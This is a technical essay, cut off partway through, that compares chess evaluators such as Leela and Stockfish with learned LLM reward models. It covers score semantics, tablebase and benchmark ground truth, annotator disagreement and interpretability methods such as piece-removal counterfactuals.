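# Board-game evaluators as testbeds for interpreting learned reward models: which lessons transfer

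## What a board evaluator and a reward model compute

A board evaluator is a learned function that takes a position in a game such as chess or Go and returns a score, usually the expected result for the player to move. Game engines use it to choose moves. A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which scores how well people, or an AI system standing in for them, would judge the answer. AI developers use it to train chatbots.

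A board evaluator and a reward model are both neural networks that output a score with no explanation attached. Each network turns its input into long lists of numbers (activations), layer after layer, and turns the last list into a score. Interpretability research tries to explain how the network gets from input to score. Much of the field's experience with learned scores comes from board games, because chess offers ways to check an explanation. A researcher who claims that a network scored a position highly because of a trapped rook can free the rook and score the position again, run a deep search, ask a grandmaster or, when few pieces remain, look up the exact result in a tablebase. Few such checks exist for a reward model. How far the methods carry over depends first on how similar the two networks are. They are built alike, but their scores differ much more in meaning.

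### The board evaluator

Chess programs divide their work between search, which looks through possible continuations, and evaluation, which scores a position as it stands. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, illustrates the division with the "Greek gift", an old bishop sacrifice. Material is equal, so White appears at first glance to have a small advantage at most. Search shows that the sacrifice leads to checkmate or extra material for White in every line, so White's advantage is in fact significant. But search can't reach the end of most games, so the evaluator has to score the positions where it stops.

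DeepMind's AlphaZero evaluates positions with a deep network that started with no chess knowledge beyond the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the network's input as a stack of 119 grids of 8×8 squares. Most of the grids mark where each side's pieces stood in the latest eight positions, and the rest encode castling rights, repetitions and move counts. Shared layers process the stack and feed two output heads. The value head predicts the result as a single number, v. The policy head gives a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, with illegal moves set to zero.

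The training data come from games that the program plays against itself. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 simulations. Each simulation walks down the tree of continuations, favouring moves that have few visits so far, that the policy head rates as likely and that lead to positions with good values. The program then picks its move in proportion to the number of visits. When the game is over, the result z is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, and every position from the game becomes a training example with two targets. The loss is

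l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where π holds the shares of search visits, p the policy head's probabilities and θ the network's weights. The first term pulls the value head towards the final result, the second pulls the policy head towards the moves that the search preferred, and the third keeps the weights small. For chess this went on for 44 million games. Since search improves on the bare network, each batch of games is slightly better than the last, as McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, explain, and the network trains on the improvement.

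So v estimates the average result when two copies of AlphaZero play on from the position, not the result of perfect play. The estimate still has a modest grounding in real results, because every label is the outcome of a finished game.

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so interpretability researchers mostly work on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same recipe. Its newer networks are transformers, the architecture behind language models, and they process the 64 squares of the board much as a language model processes the words of a text. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela network that has 15 layers and keeps 768 numbers per square. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) gives this network's training targets, which match AlphaZero's: visit counts for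 the policy head and final results for the value head.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) describes a later Leela network. Its value head averages the activations of all 64 squares, passes the average through a small layer and returns the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Engines using this design beat Stockfish, the perennial computer champion, in several online tournaments. The value head is also strong without tree search. A player that uses it to score the position after each legal move, then picks the move with the best score, reached an Elo rating of 2466, compared with 2374 for a player that follows the policy head.

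Three probabilities reduce to one number, the expected score:

E = P(win) + ½P(draw)

AlphaZero's v is E on another scale, because v = P(win) − P(loss) = 2E − 1. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gives an example from a game in which Leela, playing Black against Stockfish, could trap a white rook by pushing a pawn. The network scored the position at 40.3% win, 54.1% draw and 5.6% loss for Black, so E = 0.67. Monroe and Chalmers then removed the white pawn on b2, which improved Black's material balance by a pawn but made the trap impossible. The probabilities moved to 17.1%, 77.7% and 5.2%, and E fell to 0.56. E alone doesn't distinguish a dead draw from a wild position in which either side may win, since both can have E = 0.5.

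In the chess literature, Jenner and colleagues set the value head aside in their main analysis, and the main claims of Sandmann and colleagues also concern the policy head. A reward model corresponds to the value head and has nothing like a policy head, so some of the best-known findings about chess networks need an extra step before they apply to reward models.

Older versions of Stockfish scored a position with a weighted sum of handcrafted features such as material, mobility and king safety. Version 12, in 2020, introduced an "efficiently updatable neural network" (NNUE), an idea from shogi. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) describes the network in Stockfish 14. It has only four layers. Each input feature is a yes-or-no fact that pairs a king's square with the square of another piece, and the output is a single number, with no policy head. The network learned to predict the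 score that Stockfish's classic evaluation gives after a moderately deep search, whereas AlphaZero's value head learned from game results. The network has to be small because Stockfish calls its evaluator so often. Silver and colleagues reported that the Stockfish of their day, which still used the handcrafted sum, searched 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000.

Stockfish reports its scores in pawns, so "+1.2" means that White is better by about 1.2 pawns. Maharaj and colleagues convert −2.84 to a win probability of 16.3% and +3.99 to 90.9%, which fit the formula 1/(1 + 10^(−p/4)) for a score of p pawns. By that formula, +1.2 is about 67%. Monroe and Chalmers warn that Stockfish's scores are not directly win probabilities, and they put a score of +3 at over 99%, where the formula gives 85%. How much a pawn changes the win probability is therefore a matter of convention,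 and published conventions disagree, though nobody disputes that a score of zero means even chances.

### The reward model

A language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At the last token its final layer holds an activation h, a list of 4,096 numbers in a typical model with eight billion parameters. A large matrix turns h into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and there may be 128,000 of those. To build a reward model, developers take such a pretrained model, remove the matrix and put a single list of weights w in its place:

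r(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, h the activation after the model has processed both, and b a constant. The software library *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) organises all its methods for interpreting reward models around w, because w is the only direction in the final activations that affects the score. Reward models closely resemble chess networks in that a deep body does nearly all of the computation and a small head outputs a number. But AlphaZero's body started training from random weights, while a reward model's has already been trained on a great deal of text.

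The training data are comparisons. In the usual procedure, which Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, summarise, crowdworkers see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, following guidelines that the developer wrote. Nobody gives an answer a grade. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

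P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function. It turns a difference of 0 into a probability of one half and large differences into probabilities near 0 or 1. If y₁ is the answer that the annotator chose, training minimises

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

summed over all the pairs in the data.

Developers then use the finished reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot being trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that its later answers score higher. The reward model is usually not needed after this training, whereas a board evaluator stays in the engine and is used for every move. Christian and colleagues remark that developers tend to treat reward models as disposable. A reward model's mistakes can still affect the chatbot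 after the reward model is discarded, because the chatbot was trained to score well on it.

Several variants of the reward model were in use in 2026. ArmoRM, an open model, scores each answer on 19 objectives and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. Generative reward models write a critique of the answer before they score it, so the score depends partly on the critique, and no single w sums up the judgement. Process reward models score each step of a worked solution. They are the closest to a value head, because developers can train them to predict whether a partial solution will end in the right answer. The argument below concerns the simplest case, a model that gives each answer one score.

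### What the numbers mean

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to the same prompt at 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, so the model predicts that an annotator would choose the first answer about 82% of the time. The loss for this pair is 0.20 if the annotator chose the first answer and 1.70 if they chose the second. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference has magnitude 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so training corrects the scores more strongly when the prediction was wrong.

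Now add 10 to the score of every answer to this prompt. The two answers score 12.0 and 10.5. Their difference is still 1.5, the predicted probability is still 0.82, and the loss has not moved. The same holds for any amount, and the amount may be different for every prompt. Replace r(x, y) by r(x, y) + c(x), where c is any function of the prompt alone, and

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

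The constant b in the reward head cancels out of the loss, so training does not favor any particular value of b. The data determine only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

Preference comparisons do, in principle, fix the unit of a reward model's scores. If two answers' scores differ by 1.5, doubling both scores raises the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first answer from 0.82 to 0.95. But this works only if annotators sometimes disagree. If everyone always chose the first answer, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew, and the size of the difference would depend largely on when training stopped.

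Chess players will find the formula familiar, because Elo ratings use it. On the standard Elo scale, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Setting this equal to σ(Δ) for a reward difference Δ gives d = (400/ln 10)·Δ, or about 174 Elo points per unit of reward. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with e in place of 10, which would give 400 points, but the usual scale uses 10.) The pawn conversion that fits the figures of Maharaj and colleagues is the same curve, with 100 Elo points per pawn.

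| Difference in reward | Predicted preference | Elo points | Pawns, by the same curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 87 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 174 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 261 | 2.6 |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 521 | 5.2 |

The last column is only arithmetic and could mislead, because a shared curve does not make a reward the same sort of thing as a position score. A reward resembles a player's rating. Ratings also come from comparisons, and adding 10 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction, so someone has to fix the scale by hand. Monroe and colleagues did this for their chess networks by giving one older network the rating that an earlier paper had reported for it.

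Most chess players belong to one large pool, so setting one player's rating determines the ratings of the others in it. A reward model's training data, by contrast, only compare answers to the same prompt, so the scores for each prompt have their own undetermined constant. If a poem scores 3 and an answer to a tax question scores 1, the training data give no basis for concluding that the poem is the better answer.

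Under the Bradley–Terry formula, only the differences between a reward model's scores affect the preferences it predicts. Christian and colleagues gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each vocabulary as an answer. In one small model, "LOVE" scored 4.56, "miracle" 3.86 and "massacres" −9.31. These scores imply that "LOVE" would be preferred to "miracle" about two times in three and to "massacres" practically always. Subtracting 5 from every score would make the score for "LOVE" negative too but leave these predictions unchanged.

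Units vary just as widely between models. Nadaf ran two open reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, on the same benchmark pairs. On the pairs that tested helpfulness, the average difference between the better and the worse answer was 6.4 for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM, measured along the average of ArmoRM's 19 objectives. On a curated set of test pairs, the two models picked the right answer almost equally often, 93.5% and 94.2% of the time, so ArmoRM's smaller difference reflects the scale of its scores rather than greater doubt about which answer is better.

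A win probability has neither problem. It runs from certain loss to certain win, with even chances in the middle, and finished games can show that it is wrong. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a lost position, built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break down. Stockfish scored the position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, while the Chessformer network gave a 76.3% chance of a draw. The game was drawn. One game is weak evidence about a probability, but it is evidence about both numbers, and it doesn't depend on a comparison with any other position.

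This is why "why is this position +1.2?" is a well-posed question. The answer is whatever separates the position from an even one, which provides a meaningful zero. A reward model's score of 2.0 for an answer has no such zero. Part of the 2.0 is the prompt-dependent offset c(x), which may be quite different in two reward models that fit the data equally well, so an explanation of the whole score would partly explain an accident of training. Subtracting the average score of many answers to the same prompt gives a usable zero, but the explanation is then relative to the answers in that average. A reward model can only support comparative questions, such as "why this answer rather than that one?", and the explanation depends on which other answer is chosen.

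### Four tools

Four methods recur in work on both kinds of network. All of them operate on activations.

A probe tests whether a network's activations contain information about a concept. The researcher collects activations from many inputs, labels each input (king attacked or not, answer polite or not) and trains a small model, often a linear one, to predict the label from the activation. If this model predicts the labels accurately on new inputs, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it to compute the score.

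Sparse features turn the procedure round and start without a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with nearly all of the f's equal to zero.

A transcoder is similar, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input. The researcher then tries to name each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Monroe and colleagues used this method to find directions for forks and pins that are active on the squares involved. In a reward model, the product w·dᵢ directly measures how far feature i pushes the score up or down.

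Attribution divides a score into contributions from parts of the input or parts of the network, without changing anything inside the network. In a reward model, the contributions from parts of the network are easy to write down. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the last total is h, so w·h splits into one term per layer if one holds the final rescaling step fixed. To compare two answers to the same prompt, one subtracts their scores term by term, and b cancels. The score of the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied is harder to split this way, because the network rescales the total after every addition, so the terms no longer simply add up.

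In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on one input and stores an activation, then runs it on a second input with the stored activation in place of the corresponding one, and measures how much the output changes. A large change is evidence that this part of the network matters for the difference between the two inputs. Attribution and patching measure different things and may disagree, since later layers can compensate for a change or amplify it. Patching also needs a pair of inputs. In chess the researcher has to make the pair, for example by adding or removing a piece, while preference data for reward models already come in pairs, which Nadaf counts as an advantage. However, preference pairs can be harder to match up. Two versions of a chess position have the same 64 squares, but two answers to a prompt may differ in length and in almost every word, which makes it unclear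 which activations correspond.

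## Ground truth, search and expertise on each side

Explanations of a board-game evaluator can be checked against exact results, search and strong players, though exact results cover only a small part of chess. Reward models have some checks too, since a short program can often verify a language model's arithmetic. The gap is widest for search, because a finished answer has no next moves to search through.

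### Exact results on the board

A tablebase lists every legal position with a given set of pieces, along with the result of perfect play, the moves that keep that result, and a count such as the number of moves to checkmate. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free tablebase for seven pieces, announced on the chess site Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. A game starts with 32 pieces, so this tablebase covers none of the opening and almost none of the middlegame. In Go, researchers can solve certain constructed endgame puzzles exactly, but not the opening or middlegame.

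Anyone explaining a network's score for a position needs the exact result to know whether they are explaining a correct evaluation, such as a recognised win, or an error, such as a missed draw.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to count Leela's mistakes. For nine kinds of endgame with three or four pieces, they had Leela choose a move in every position where the choice could change the result. A move counted as a mistake only if it gave up a win or turned a draw into a loss, so winning slowly was not a mistake. With a queen against a rook, the policy head of a strong Leela network made 4,011 mistakes in about 1.58 million positions, while the same network with 400 simulations of search made 46.

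Haque and colleagues also ran deeper searches, of 800 and 1,600 simulations, and Haque (2021), the master's thesis behind the study, adds a sample of positions with five pieces. The average error rates were:

| Simulations | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (policy head alone) | 0.0092% | 0.2306% | 1.8573% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.0857% |
| 800 | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.0516% |
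| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.0278% |

The bare network's error rate rises steeply with each extra piece. The last column comes from a 1% sample of a single endgame, queen and rook against queen, so that endgame may account for part of the rise. Still, the trend gives little reason to think the network is nearly perfect with 20 pieces on the board, where nobody can count its mistakes.

Haque also used the tablebases to sort positions by the number of moves to checkmate, and found that the bare network erred most at distances that few positions have, even when those distances were short. This looks like a shortage of training examples, but Haque did not count how often such positions came up in Leela's training games, so the explanation remains a guess.

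All these figures concern the choice of moves. Haque left a systematic study of the value head, the counterpart of a reward model, to future work. Individual positions suggest that its errors can be large. In one, White has a pawn on c7, one step from promotion, and a king on c4, in check from a black rook on b4. Moving the king to d3 or d5 wins, while c3 only draws. On a scale from −1 to 1, the value head gave 0.91 to the drawn position, and 0.85 and 0.39 to the two won ones.

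Stockfish's moves without search give something closer to an error rate for scores, because its network has no policy head and the moves presumably come from comparing scores. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, had both engines choose moves without search in endgames with three to five pieces. Stockfish gave up 1.47% of the wins and 1.67% of the draws, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. However, some of Stockfish's mistakes may not come from its network, because Sadmine and colleagues had set its strength to an Elo rating of 2850, and at reduced strength it is programmed to pick a weaker move sometimes.

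For positions with more than seven pieces, "the truth about a position" means the score from a deep search, which is usually a good approximation. But Haque describes a position with queen and rook against queen in which Leela picked a winning move with up to 36 simulations, drawing moves with 37 to 80,187, and a winning move again with more. Without a tablebase, a researcher who compared 30 simulations with 50,000 would have concluded that the shallow search was wrong. The drawn fortress that Stockfish scored at +7 shows the same problem on a fuller board.

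### What counts as correct for a reward model

The nearest thing to a tablebase for reward models is a benchmark with an answer key. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, collected 1,865 prompts, most of them real questions from users. In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model passes if it gives the correct answer the highest score. Guessing would achieve 25%. The best of the more than 100 models that they evaluated, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. The basis of the answer key differs greatly between domains:

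| Domain | Basis of the answer key | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models agree on which answers are accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | Majority vote among answers, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | GPT-4o applies a rubric, then a manual check | 96.7 |
| Focus | Wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt | 98.4 |
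| Ties | Manual check | 81.2 |

Only the answer key for precise instructions resembles a tablebase, because a program can check with certainty whether an answer contains a "u". In factuality, "correct" means that two language models agreed, so a reward model that disagrees with the key may be right. The best model scored lowest on precise instructions, where the key is most reliable. This is a reason not to read its 84.1% score as the share of answers it judges correctly, though it doesn't prove that the other keys are unreliable, because the tasks also differ in difficulty.

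The ties domain covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which have several right answers. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right ones similar scores. Haque and colleagues handled the same situation in chess by accepting any move that kept the win.

The top accuracy has changed little since then. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0% on RewardBench 2 for a method in which a language model reasons about an answer using written evaluation criteria. Among the models in its comparison that give only a scalar score, the best is the same Skywork model, still at 84.1%.

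An answer key can show where a reward model fails as well as how often. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reprints scores on RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs sorted by difficulty. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 chose correctly in 88.9% of the easy pairs and 42.1% of the hard ones. A model that merely couldn't tell the answers apart would score about 50%, so something in the hard pairs must have pulled it towards the wrong answer. Researchers can look for the cause of these known errors, as they can with errors identified by tablebases in chess.

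In mathematics and programming, a checker can often determine whether an answer is right. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion Reward Models* that developers in these areas can train a chatbot on the checker's verdict instead of a learned reward. Developers rely on reward models for tasks that have no checker. Similarly, a chess engine with a tablebase doesn't need its evaluator in the endgames the tablebase covers. In both fields, researchers can verify explanations most firmly where the learned score matters least, and they have to argue that the findings hold elsewhere.

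Benchmark accuracy also leaves out much of what a reward model does. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as a ground-truth reward. In symbols, with r_G for the ground-truth reward, a pair counts as correct if

sign(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) = sign(r_G(x, y₁) − r_G(x, y₂)).

Neither the size of the difference nor the arbitrary offset c(x) affects accuracy, so accuracy is a fair test of a comparative score. But during RLHF the reward model scores answers from the chatbot being trained, and if these differ much from the benchmark's answers, the measured accuracy may be misleading.

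Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The models' scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. They then used 17 reward models to train a chatbot. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% on the benchmark produced chatbots of about the same quality, and some high scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the chatbot. An explanation that holds up on benchmark answers may therefore miss what drives a reward model's scores during training.

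### Search and the line it returns

In Haque's endgames, search corrected nearly all of the network's mistakes. Search also returns the principal variation, the line of play behind the corrected score, which chess players usually use to explain an engine's evaluation.

Haque gives a position with White's king on a3 and pawn on d2 against Black's king on b1 and pawn on g7. Pushing the pawn to d4 wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws. The value head rated the king move slightly higher, at 0.15 to 0.11, and with up to 1,600 simulations Leela played it. At about 2,200 simulations the average value of the pawn push rose sharply, and from 2,700 on Leela played the push. In the line the search had found, both pawns advance and promote, White's one move earlier. White's new queen gives two checks, which drive the black king to d1, and then a third check from a1. The king has to step off the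 first rank, and White takes the black queen that stood behind it on g1. The value head gave 0.99 to the position after the third check.

Readers can follow this argument without trusting the network. If they suspect that Black has a better defence, they can suggest a move and the search will find a reply. The line leads from a position that is hard to judge to one where White wins a queen, which any club player can judge.

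A reward model scores an answer once it is complete. No opponent replies, and there is no later position whose score could correct the first one. Developers do combine reward models with a kind of search, usually best-of-N sampling, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This search compares different answers without exploring the consequences of any of them, and it leaves every score unchanged. Wang and colleagues tried best-of-N with five reward models on tasks with checkable answers. Accuracy kept rising with N for their own two models, but it levelled off or fell for some of the others, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model overrates.

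In some designs, extra computation can make the score of a finished answer more accurate. Wang and colleagues' reward model draws its score at random from a learned distribution, and any number of draws can be averaged. On RewardBench 2, going from one draw to 32 raised the accuracy of one version from 56.5% to 65.6%. ArmoRM, which learned from the same data but gives a single fixed score, reached 66.5%, so the averaging mostly removed noise that the random draws had added. A chess search improves its score by evaluating new positions, which also gives it a line of moves to support that score.

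### Scoring an unfinished solution

A partial solution to a mathematics problem can be continued, which restores some of what search offers. Using continuations to evaluate a position is an idea from games. Haque recounts that Abramson scored Othello positions by averaging the results of random games played from them to the end, and that this beat an evaluation function experts had written by hand. Such playouts, or rollouts, were a standard part of game programs until AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, dropped them and relied on its network's evaluation alone. Math-Shepherd, a process reward model for mathematics, learned from rollouts in which a language model finishes a partial solution.

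Suppose a chatbot is asked for 17 × 24, which is 408, and its first step is to split the product into 17 × 20 + 17 × 4. To score this step, a language model completes the solution eight times from there, and a program compares each final answer with 408. If seven match, the step scores 7/8 = 0.875. The chatbot's second step is "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58", which is wrong because 17 × 4 is 68. Of eight completions from this point, seven keep the error and end in 398, while one corrects it and ends in 408, so the second step scores 1/8 = 0.125. The drop of 0.75 between the two scores locates the mistake in the second step.

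In general, with N completions,

V ≈ (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N)/N,

where zᵢ is 1 if completion i reaches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The standard error is √(V(1 − V)/N), which is about 0.12 for both steps in the example. A drop of 0.75 is far too large to be chance, but a drop of one eighth could easily be. To bring the standard error down to 0.01 would take about 1,100 completions per step. It makes more sense to train a network on many noisy estimates, as AlphaZero trains its value head on the results of single games. The scoring rule matters too: if a step counted as good whenever at least one completion succeeded, both steps in the example would pass.

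The estimate depends on which model writes the completions. A strong model recovers from more errors, so the same faulty step gets a higher score, while a weak model may fail after a good step. AlphaZero's v similarly depends on how well AlphaZero plays the rest of the game. A completion can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

A set of rollouts is also not quite the same as a principal variation. In chess a single good reply can refute a move, so a principal variation has to contain the best play for both sides, and an average over random games can hide the refutation. A mathematics problem has no opponent, so averaging is more reasonable there. But the method still needs a final answer that a program can check, which rules out tasks like writing a letter of condolence, where a half-written draft can be continued but there is no answer key for the finished letter.

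### People who can judge a claim

Over centuries, chess players have named the features of a position, and a program can compute many of them from the board, such as whether a pawn is under attack. Someone explaining a score therefore starts with a list of candidate features. Strong players can judge whether a proposed explanation makes sense, or even learn from it, as the grandmaster study under "Checking explanations against engines and people" shows.

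Sadmine and colleagues used this kind of knowledge to choose what to test. They measured how often the engines went wrong when the opponent's last pawn was under attack, because human players seldom miss the chance to capture it. With a queen and rook against a pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87% of Stockfish's mistakes in won positions but in only 57.5% of the positions it played correctly, so Stockfish was about five times as likely to go wrong when the pawn was under attack. In most of the other endgames, mistakes were less likely when the pawn was under attack, and for Leela this was true in all eight. The concept came from human players and its exact labels came from the rules of chess. Checking the engines' moves against the tablebase then showed that a plausible explanation held for one engine in one endgame, which is a more thorough test than most explanations of reward models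 have had.

The people who supply the data for reward models agree with each other much less. Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63% for an early set of comparisons from Anthropic, where chance would give 50%. They also measured disagreement in two newer data sets. In HelpSteer2, several people rated the helpfulness of the same answer from 0 to 4, and their ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of the answers. In MultiPref, several people compared the same two answers, and for 46% of the pairs some preferred one answer and some the other.

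Such disagreement limits how well any reward model can do. If a share p of annotators prefers the first answer, two annotators picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.63 gives p ≈ 0.75, which corresponds to a reward difference of only about 1.1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. A reward model that always sided with the majority would then match a randomly chosen annotator at most about three times in four, and less often if some pairs are more contested than others. Wang and colleagues list a score of 70.6% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on a separate benchmark of human preferences. That may be close to the highest achievable score, depending on how often that benchmark's annotators agreed.

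Wang and colleagues lean towards the view that annotators disagree because they want different things, rather than because they make mistakes. They note that the ratings often form separate clusters instead of scattering around an average, and that 87% of the comparisons for harmlessness in MultiPref were fully consistent, which would be odd if annotators were careless, though perhaps many of those pairs contained nothing harmful in either answer. But their figures also point to error. In HelpSteer2, people disagreed about correctness almost as often as about helpfulness, and 42% of answers had correctness ratings at least two points apart. Whether an answer is correct is mostly a matter of fact, so differing values can't explain much of that. Some raters must have missed errors or read the scale differently. Error and differing preferences are clearly both at work, but the figures don't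 show in what proportion. Asking the same people again after a few weeks would help, because differences in values should persist, while careless slips should often disappear.

If half the annotators like bluntness and a reward model gives a blunt answer a low score, the score reflects how training averaged over people. An explanation shouldn't treat it as an error in the way that 0.91 for a drawn endgame is an error. Malik and colleagues avoided this problem by building their benchmark around correctness, because preferences are subjective. *UXBench Pro* (2026) argues that such benchmarks don't measure whether a reward model captures the preferences of different users.

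A reward model can also predict the spread of opinion, which repeated annotation makes measurable, as the model of Wang and colleagues does. It produced separate clusters of scores for 63% of the answers on which people's helpfulness ratings were polarised, but also for 38% of those on which people nearly agreed, so the spread of its scores is a rough guide to real disagreement.

### The answer and the network

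We use tablebases, searches and annotators to judge whether a position is won or which answer is better. We can call these judgments domain ground truth. An explanation of a score, however, is a claim about the network, so its truth depends on what the network computes. We can call the facts about that computation network ground truth, and solving the game doesn't provide them.

In the drawn endgame that Leela's value head scored at 0.91, a player might say that the king on c3 attacks the rook on b4, and that the network raised White's score because of this attack. That may be right, but the network may instead have responded to the pawn on c7 and hardly at all to the rook, or to some pattern that no player has a name for. The tablebase shows that 0.91 is far too high, but not which explanation is true. Correct scores are no easier to explain, because a network can produce the right number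 for a reason that fails in another position.

Principal variations can cause the same confusion. The line with the three queen checks explains why pushing the pawn wins, but not why the value head gave the push 0.11, because the value head produced that number before any search had found the line. Presenting the line as the network's reason would assume a calculation that the network may never have made. Similarly, a benchmark label can show that a reward model scored the wrong answer higher, but not that the answer's length was the cause.

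The two sides are much closer to equal on questions about the network itself. Anyone with the weights of Leela or an open reward model can change the input and rerun the network, or replace an activation and measure the effect, as often as they like. Neither side has a table of what the network computes, unless researchers deliberately build a bias into it, as in the cases under "Board evaluators and reward models with a planted answer". Board games still have an indirect advantage. Exact results show which scores are wrong, and so which are most worth explaining. The rules provide concept labels without annotators. A tablebase can show that a concept has no bearing on the result, so a network relying on it would be making a mistake.

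### The test for each method

For each explanation method, the following sections identify which check it uses (the rules, exact results, search or expert judgement), whether it needs that check to produce an explanation or only to verify one, and what could replace the check if reward models lack it.

Whether a method transfers to reward models depends mostly on whether it needs search or ground truth to produce its findings, or only to verify them. A method that analyzes principal variations can't be used without search, because search generates them. A method that uses a tablebase only to confirm its findings will still produce findings about a reward model, but it will be hard to know how far to believe them.

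The answers lead to one of three verdicts on each method or finding. It transfers as it stands if reward models have everything it needs. If they lack a check it needs, it transfers only with a named substitute that can do the same job. "Human evaluation" is too vague to count as a substitute unless the description includes who judges what, and against which standard. If no substitute exists, the method or finding does not transfer.

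Whether a method transfers can depend on the kind of answer being judged. Counting errors against exact results transfers unchanged to instructions that a program can check. For matters of taste, repeated annotation has to replace the exact results, and it measures what people prefer, not which answer is better. Explanation by principal variation transfers to a half-finished mathematics solution, with sampled completions and an answer checker in place of search, but not to a finished poem.

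## Explaining a score by changing the input

The most direct way to find out why an evaluator gave a score is to change the input and score it again. If White's advantage disappears when a knight is removed, the advantage depended on the knight. Researchers call the altered input a counterfactual. The method works on any evaluator that one can run, even without access to its activations. In chess, the pieces are obvious candidates for removal, and a program can check whether the altered position is legal. Text has no such obvious units and no test of legality, so much of the work on reward models goes into finding substitutes for them.

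### Taking a piece off the board

Write E(P) for the score of position P. The value of a piece x in that position is

v(x) = E(P) − E(P without x).

In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) used Stockfish 17 to compute 12,263,049 of these values for the pieces in 533,540 positions from grandmaster games. They left out the kings because a position without a king is illegal.

Tang and colleagues could not compute about 1% of the values. Some failed because Stockfish can return different results from run to run when it uses several processor cores, and others because removing the piece made the position illegal. In a game from the 2023 world championship, for example, a black rook on g6 shields its king on h7 from a white piece on e4. With White to move, removing the rook would leave Black in check on White's turn, which the rules forbid. Such removals fail because the piece was protecting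 a king, so the missing values are unlikely to be a random sample. The team did not investigate whether their absence introduces a bias.

They used the values to train small networks that predict a piece's value without running the engine. A network given only the piece's type, colour and square was off by 0.78 pawns on average in new games. A network also given a summary of the whole board was off by 0.65 pawns, 16% less. This second network valued a black bishop on g7 at 4.5 pawns when it faced a wall of white pawns and at 9.5 when it was on an open diagonal, while the simpler networks predicted 5.4 in both cases. So a piece's surroundings matter, though an error of 0.65 pawns is still large. Some of that error may be because the summary left out whose turn it was.

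The removal values of the heavy pieces look odd when averaged over all positions. The table compares them with grandmaster Larry Kaufman's middlegame values, with a pawn as 1 in both columns.

| Piece | Removal value | Kaufman's value |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3.29 | 3.25 |
| Bishop | 3.54 | 3.5 |
| Rook | 3.77 | 5 |
| Queen | 5.14 | 9.75 |

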